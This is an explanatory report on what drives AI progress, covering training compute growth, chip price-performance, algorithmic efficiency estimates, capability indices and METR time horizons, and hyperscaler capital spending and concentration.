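# What sustains AI progress and what could stop it: hardware, software, research output, bottlenecks and the investment bubble

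## What does AI progress depend on, and how is it measured?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) today uses neural networks, which are mathematical models with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by *training* the model on text, images or practice problems. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's errors. Running the finished model to produce answers is called *inference*. Training and inference both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which specialised chips perform. This arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. A model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

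AI systems have improved a great deal since about 2010. Over the same years, companies bought more and better chips, researchers found methods that need less computation, and the number of AI papers rose. A common explanation is that AI keeps improving because hardware, software and research output keep growing. If that is right, an electricity shortage or a loss of investor confidence should eventually slow AI progress. But these trends could occur together without one causing another, and the explanation does not show how much each input contributes.

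### An accounting identity

A better method reaches the same result with less arithmetic. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, relative to an earlier method, so a method that gets there with a third of the FLOP is three times as efficient. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*: the FLOP that the developer would have needed with the older method. And since training compute is money times what the money buys,

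*effective compute = spending × computing work per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.*

This is true by definition. Because growth factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year a developer triples its spending on training, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 3 × 1.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold. In doublings (logarithms to base 2), that is 1.585 + 0.585 + 1.585 = 3.755. Spending and algorithmic efficiency each account for 42% of the growth, and cheaper computing accounts for 16%.

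"Spending" here means the money spent on one training run, which is a small part of the industry's total spending. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips. Developers could therefore keep enlarging their biggest runs for a while even if the total stock of chips grew slowly.

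The identity omits both research papers and data. Any effect papers have on progress comes from raising algorithmic efficiency or making chips cheaper. Data still matters, because a developer without enough of it cannot make good use of more compute.

The shares also can't be used to predict what would happen if one factor stopped growing, because the factors may depend on each other. Epoch AI argues that the most important algorithmic advances are general methods for using more compute, and cites some evidence that researchers need growing compute to develop them. In that case, a freeze on spending would also slow efficiency gains, and the 42% in the illustration would understate the damage. Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty in its forecast, which Google DeepMind commissioned. If compute is not the bottleneck, capabilities could improve faster than Epoch AI predicts.

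### Why steady gains have needed exponential growth

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. The usual form is a power law. For effective compute *C*,

*error = floor + a × C^(−α).*

The floor is error that no amount of compute removes. The second term is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls.

If α = 0.05, again as an illustration, a developer who wants to halve the reducible error must multiply compute by a number *k* for which k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about 1.05 million. This takes about six years if effective compute rises tenfold a year, but about a million years if the developer starts with one unit and adds one more each year. The next halving requires another factor of a million. The factor is very sensitive to the exponent (at α = 0.1 it is only about a thousand), but under any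 power law, equal proportional cuts in error require multiplying compute by the same factor each time. Steady progress has therefore needed exponential growth in compute, and it would slow noticeably if that growth became linear.

However, a model's error is different from its ability. Epoch AI observes that performance on a task tends to improve predictably once scaling begins to produce real progress on it, but that some tasks have shown little progress so far. New methods can also change what a given amount of compute achieves. Epoch AI gives the example of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks and brought sudden gains on several tests.

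### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers measure models' abilities directly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many of them into one scale. It estimates each model's score and each benchmark's difficulty together, relying on models that took several of the tests. According to Globaia, a site that charts the results, Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, so old scores can move by a few points. It has also changed the statistical method behind the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

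Neither Epoch AI's index nor OpenAI's version of it shows a slowdown. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, Epoch AI finds, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That is 24 points higher than GPT-5 in August 2025, or a rise of about 19 points a year, though a rate based on only two models is not very reliable. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*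 (2026).

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that measuring the speed of progress requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that AI has no such scale. Benchmarks can rank models fairly well, but a small increase in score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. The straight line on the ECI is therefore consistent with the idea that each multiplication of inputs produces a similar improvement, but it cannot prove it, because equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in ability.

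The benchmarks also leave out some of what real work requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task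 length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. An AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a faster rate, a doubling every four months, for the plot before its latest revision. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that also implies a faster rate, with a doubling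 roughly every 4.3 months. This is weak confirmation, since the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

By the spring of 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially, as Newsroom America reports. The models' judgment lags behind; when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

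Errors in human completion times affect the growth rate in METR's time horizon trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to be more cautious about the growth rate. His reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems shows that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and a run of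 quick doublings in the easier range would make progress look faster than it is.

The biggest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and the people who set the human times come to them without background knowledge, much as a new hire would. Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that models can do real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and he thinks the gap is widening. Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for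 writing the code that serves models to users.

### Slower progress, no progress, and lost money

People who predict that AI will "hit a wall" or that "the bubble will burst" may mean quite different things. Progress could slow: models would still improve each year, but by less, as if the ECI rose by 6 points a year and not 14. In the earlier illustration, suppose spending levels off while the other two factors keep growing. Effective compute then rises 4.5-fold a year, which is 2.17 doublings in place of 3.755, or 58% of the old pace. (That assumes the other factors do not suffer, which is doubtful.)

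Progress would stop altogether only if every factor stopped growing or if extra effective compute stopped producing better models. Flat spending alone would not stop it, because a constant budget buys more computing as chips improve, and the same amount of computing achieves more as methods improve.

Investors can lose money without either of these things happening. Much of the money for AI hardware is *capital expenditure* (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A large part of it comes from the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet and, by extension, Meta and Oracle). Suppose one of them spends $10 billion on a data centre that earns back only $6 billion. Its shareholders lose $4 billion, but the chips still run, and anyone who buys the data centre cheaply gets cheap computing. The loss slows AI only if companies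 build less afterwards. A company could also make a good profit while progress slowed, if it stopped enlarging its training runs and sold the models it already had.

### What would show that an input causes progress?

Chips, spending and papers have all grown for years while models improved, so each correlates with progress whether or not it contributes anything. Experiments are the best way to find out what does contribute. A developer can train the same kind of model with different amounts of compute, or keep compute fixed and change the method, and compare the results. Because of such experiments, the evidence that compute and algorithms cause progress is stronger than the evidence that a rising number of papers does. The number of papers might even be rising because of progress, since success attracts researchers.

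Random assignment can also help isolate the effect of research tools. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, the better model is the likely cause. However, the study covers only one task, and faster work on one script does not necessarily mean faster progress for a whole company.

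Nobody can randomly assign a country's chip supply or a company's budget, so the best evidence that such inputs matter comes from shortages that affect some developers but not others. If an input matters, the affected developers should fall behind after a plausible delay. If they don't, it mattered less than its growth suggested.

The question is hard to answer without such a break, as a dispute over Anthropic shows. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) Naam objects that Anthropic was partly catching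 up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic had METR redact some of the key evidence. A cleaner test would be a company that gained better AI assistants or more chips, but not both.

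## How much computing power is being added, and who pays for it?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, running estimates updated in November 2026. The 90% range for the annual rate is four- to sixfold. Developers enlarge training runs mainly by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer.

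Epoch AI fitted separate trends to chip speed, chip count and run length for the largest models since 2018. Each year the chips were 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth in training compute, more chips for 40% and longer runs for 33%. Multiplying the three rates gives annual growth of about 3.6 times, less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measures directly over the same period, because many models lack data on one or more of the factors. Developers also seem to keep their chips slightly busier each year, but only 22 models have figures for this and Epoch AI left it out.

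### What a dollar buys

Faster chips usually cost more, so chip speed alone does not show how much of the growth in computing power developers had to pay for. That depends on *price-performance*, the computing speed bought per dollar of hardware. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 35%.

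Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as most new spending shifted to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer. Over a longer period, the average gain is the same 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold in about nine years.

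These figures use the chips' rated peak speeds, and real work often runs well below them. They also leave out the server around the chip. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, the remaining 3.36-fold growth (5 / 1.49) has to come from longer training runs and more expensive clusters, the groups of linked chips that carry out a run. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which leaves 2.4-fold annual growth to come from more expensive clusters.

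| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.49× | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| More expensive clusters | 2.4× | 54% |

About three-quarters of the growth came from using more hardware or using it for longer, and developers have to pay for both. With the older figure of 1.35 for price-performance, that share would be just over four-fifths. The split is approximate because the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and the others start in 2020. Given Epoch AI's ranges, cheaper computing could account for between 17% and 37% of the growth.

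Estimates of training costs support the same conclusion, though not all as strongly. Epoch AI estimates that costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.36 above. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found a slower rise of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for the most compute-intensive models. If compute for those models grew 4.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's average since 2010, spending would account for about 59% of the growth. Chips and staff were the biggest expenses for models such as GPT-4, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up only 2–6% of the total. An electricity shortage would therefore matter mainly because chips could not run without power, and much less because power became expensive.

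Switching to lower-precision arithmetic can temporarily raise the hardware share. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory. Epoch AI's measure of price-performance multiplies operations by the length of the numbers, so it leaves out this gain. But training compute is a count of operations, whatever the length of the numbers, so a switch to shorter numbers adds to the 49%. In the past, Epoch AI found, new number formats took three to four years to spread widely. Doubling the operations per second over that time would add 19–26% a year and raise the hardware share from 25% to 36–39% during the switch. Developers can only do this a few times, because numbers with too few bits aren't accurate enough for training.

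### How far better chips would go alone

If budgets and the length of training runs stayed constant, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months. A tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months. Even this slower growth assumes that chip designers would keep improving their products at the same pace if customers stopped increasing their spending, which is uncertain because sales fund the design work.

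Longer runs cannot make up the difference for much longer, because waiting has a cost. A developer who starts a long run commits to today's chips and methods, while a competitor who starts later gets better ones. Suppose the release date is fixed, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *T* years then delivers effective compute proportional to

*T × e^(−gT),*

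which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same figure as in Epoch AI's own analysis. With the newer price-performance figure it would be 8 months.

On current trends, the largest runs reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. To keep enlarging their runs fivefold a year, developers would then have to increase the cost of their clusters 3.4-fold a year, up from 2.4-fold. Epoch AI suggests they could build clusters faster or spread a run over several clusters.

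### From bigger runs to other uses

GPT-5 is a prominent exception to the fivefold trend. OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Traditionally, most of the compute went into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead used a smaller model and expanded *post-training*, the later stages, which include reinforcement learning. A smaller model suits this approach because the model has to generate every practice attempt itself, and a smaller one needs less compute for each attempt.

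Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes that OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. To continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. That is about twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in total to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

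Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, but it is hard to tell whether it did because there appears to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra or any other leading closed model of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index thus kept rising steadily while outsiders could not confirm that training compute was still growing fivefold.

The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. In a later analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final runs account for a minority of developers' spending on compute for research and development. A developer can therefore improve its models by running more or larger experiments, which the finished model's FLOP count does not include.

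Inference is also taking up more of the hardware, and FLOP are a poor measure of the capacity for it. To produce each piece of text, a chip must read the model's numbers from memory, so the speed of memory and of the links between chips often matters more than the speed of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that includes these speeds. By this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. The index measures what the chips could do, not how much companies used them, but use seems to be growing rapidly inside the developers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, doubled roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Some of this inference is research, which makes it harder to tell how much compute goes into improving models and how much into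 using them.

### The stock of chips

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that would provide the same computing power. The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, since installation takes three to six months.

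The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025. It has grown faster than sales because it started from a small base, but the difference is shrinking. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was added during the year. Sales 2.5 times as large would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 figure. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will also settle at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

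The computing power of the largest single site has grown faster than the total. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Unless another company takes the record first, growth would slow to a doubling roughly every 11 months.

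The leading developers' computing power has also grown faster than the industry's as a whole. OpenAI disclosed that the power capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly fourfold growth a year. Even so, OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Other uses include open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

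OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore increase their computing power faster than the world total grows for a few years by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's. For the world's stock of compute to quadruple every year, sales would eventually have to quadruple every year too. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers possible, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029 at that rate, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly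 speeds up the economy.

### What the large companies are spending

Most of this money is capital expenditure by four hyperscalers: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. They spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a record and 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined guidance for the full year is $720–740 billion.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
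|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent 84% as much as in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Epoch AI says hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, which implies roughly $425 billion for that year. The 2026 guidance would mean another increase of about 70%.

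Microsoft's part of the total is uncertain because sources disagree about which year its $170 billion covers. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report, dates it to the fiscal year ending in June 2027 in one passage and to calendar 2027 in another, while Fitzgerald counts it as 2026. Microsoft had lowered the figure from $175 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it wanted less.

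This spending and better chips together roughly explain the growth in chip sales. If spending rises 1.7-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, sales of computing power should grow 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate Epoch AI observes. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 57% of that growth and better chips for 43%. Better chips account for a smaller share of the growth in the largest training runs, because developers have also made those runs longer and used a growing share of the industry's chips for them.

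But capex is only a rough guide to spending on AI chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Microsoft put about 75% of its capex into short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, so its spending on these assets grew faster than its total capex, which rose about 30%.

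The companies have so far given few figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report, cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers. 聯合新聞網 puts Alphabet's spending alone above $300 billion, but in the quoted remarks the company's finance chief gives no figure and promises details with the next quarterly results.

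Until recently the four could pay for all this from the profits of their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and online retail. In the third quarter, free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, turned negative at three of them. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Together the four spent about $27 billion more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June projection that capital expenditure at these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in that same quarter. Further increases in spending will depend more on borrowing and other outside money.

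AI developers pay for part of the hardware indirectly, by renting it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's first Colossus site and part of the second.

### How few companies decide

Many kinds of business use AI chips, but a few companies own most of them, and their share is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. SpaceX may become another large buyer. Finance.ua reports that it plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be more than any of the four has in its guidance for 2026.

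Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's designs make up much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. AMD and China's Huawei are the other two large designers. Most of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, to make their most advanced chips. Nvidia's four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

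Governments directly own only a small share of computing power. The best available figure comes second-hand from Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of an Epoch AI study. It says that private companies control 80% of global compute, which would leave at most a fifth for governments, universities and other public bodies. The public share has probably fallen because the big companies have expanded so quickly.

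Chinese spending could only partly offset a cut in American spending. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China's share of the money may be larger than its share of the computing power, because its buyers have often had to accept less performance per dollar. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under American export rules, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

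## How much do better algorithms contribute?

Researchers can track chips and spending through shipments and company accounts, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform for their training compute. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From this comparison, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. Calling this gain "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because it includes every source of higher scores other than compute, such as better training data.

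### Two ways to estimate efficiency

One way to measure this is to pick a test score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. In an early study that did this for image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019 (recounted in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). That is about 1.7-fold a year.

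This method assumes little about how performance depends on compute. But it needs a test that stays useful for years and models with known training compute. Both are scarce, so trends are often based on a handful of models, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

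The other way to measure algorithmic progress is to fit a formula to many past systems, with performance depending on both compute and release date. Any improvement that compute does not explain counts as algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold, and people usually round it to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold.

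The formula assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimate is too low. It is too high if the better methods belong to developers with little compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for these differences between developers could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate because both improved together over the whole period. When Epoch AI recalculated the interval with newer data, it widened to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

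### Why later estimates are higher

Later estimates are higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) studied leading models across many benchmarks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measured how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI has also published a best guess that includes post-training. The last column below assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year.

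| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 38% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× | 53% |
| Epoch AI | All training, a best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 59% |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× | Not comparable |

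Ho, Denain and colleagues first put all models on one scale of ability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assume that

*ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,*

where *k* is how much ability rises with compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they need models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same gain from compute alone would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

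Because *k* appears in an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated efficiency gain. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the whole range of 1- to 50-fold, algorithms could account for 0% to 71% of the growth in effective compute.

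Scher used the first method. He took several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and for each score fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the slowest rested on two models released five weeks apart. A commenter suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. Scher guessed that the compute needed would fall 20-fold over the following year.

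Scher's 16- to 60-fold estimate differs from the older one mostly because it measures how fast the compute needed to reproduce a given ability falls. A developer who is catching up can train on the output of a bigger existing model, and nobody counts that model's compute. The first developer to reach a new level has no such help, so the estimate does not mean that algorithms alone increase effective compute at the frontier that fast. Scher's period also includes reasoning models, which the 2024 study could not cover, and newer models may have trained on material close to the test questions.

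Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find a similar contrast in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separate the effects of compute, release date, developer and individual model on scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold. But at the frontier, compute explained 77% of the best model's score in the first part of the period and 88% in the last.

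The frontier result probably overstates compute's contribution. In the data, the best model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, but at fivefold growth a year it would have risen only about 14-fold over the same period. The data set's early leader was a Llama model, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. With a 14-fold rise, shared algorithmic progress would account for 43% of the growth in effective compute instead of 19%.

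### Testing the improvements one at a time

These estimates don't show which improvements produced the gains. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tried to trace the gains to particular inventions, starting from the 2024 study's estimate of a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023.

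Their first experiments were *ablations*, in which they replaced one modern component of a model with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. The model was a small *transformer* with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Almost all current language models use the transformer design.

| Modern component | What it does | Efficiency gain |
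|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each word stands | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of adjustments during training | Under 1.05× |

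The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern components with older versions at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the model would have become 3.55 times as expensive to train, but it became only 1.33 times as expensive. They suggest that modern components work better together, so a single old component reduces efficiency more in a new model than it did in an old one. Multiplying the gains measured by reverting one component at a time therefore overstates the total.

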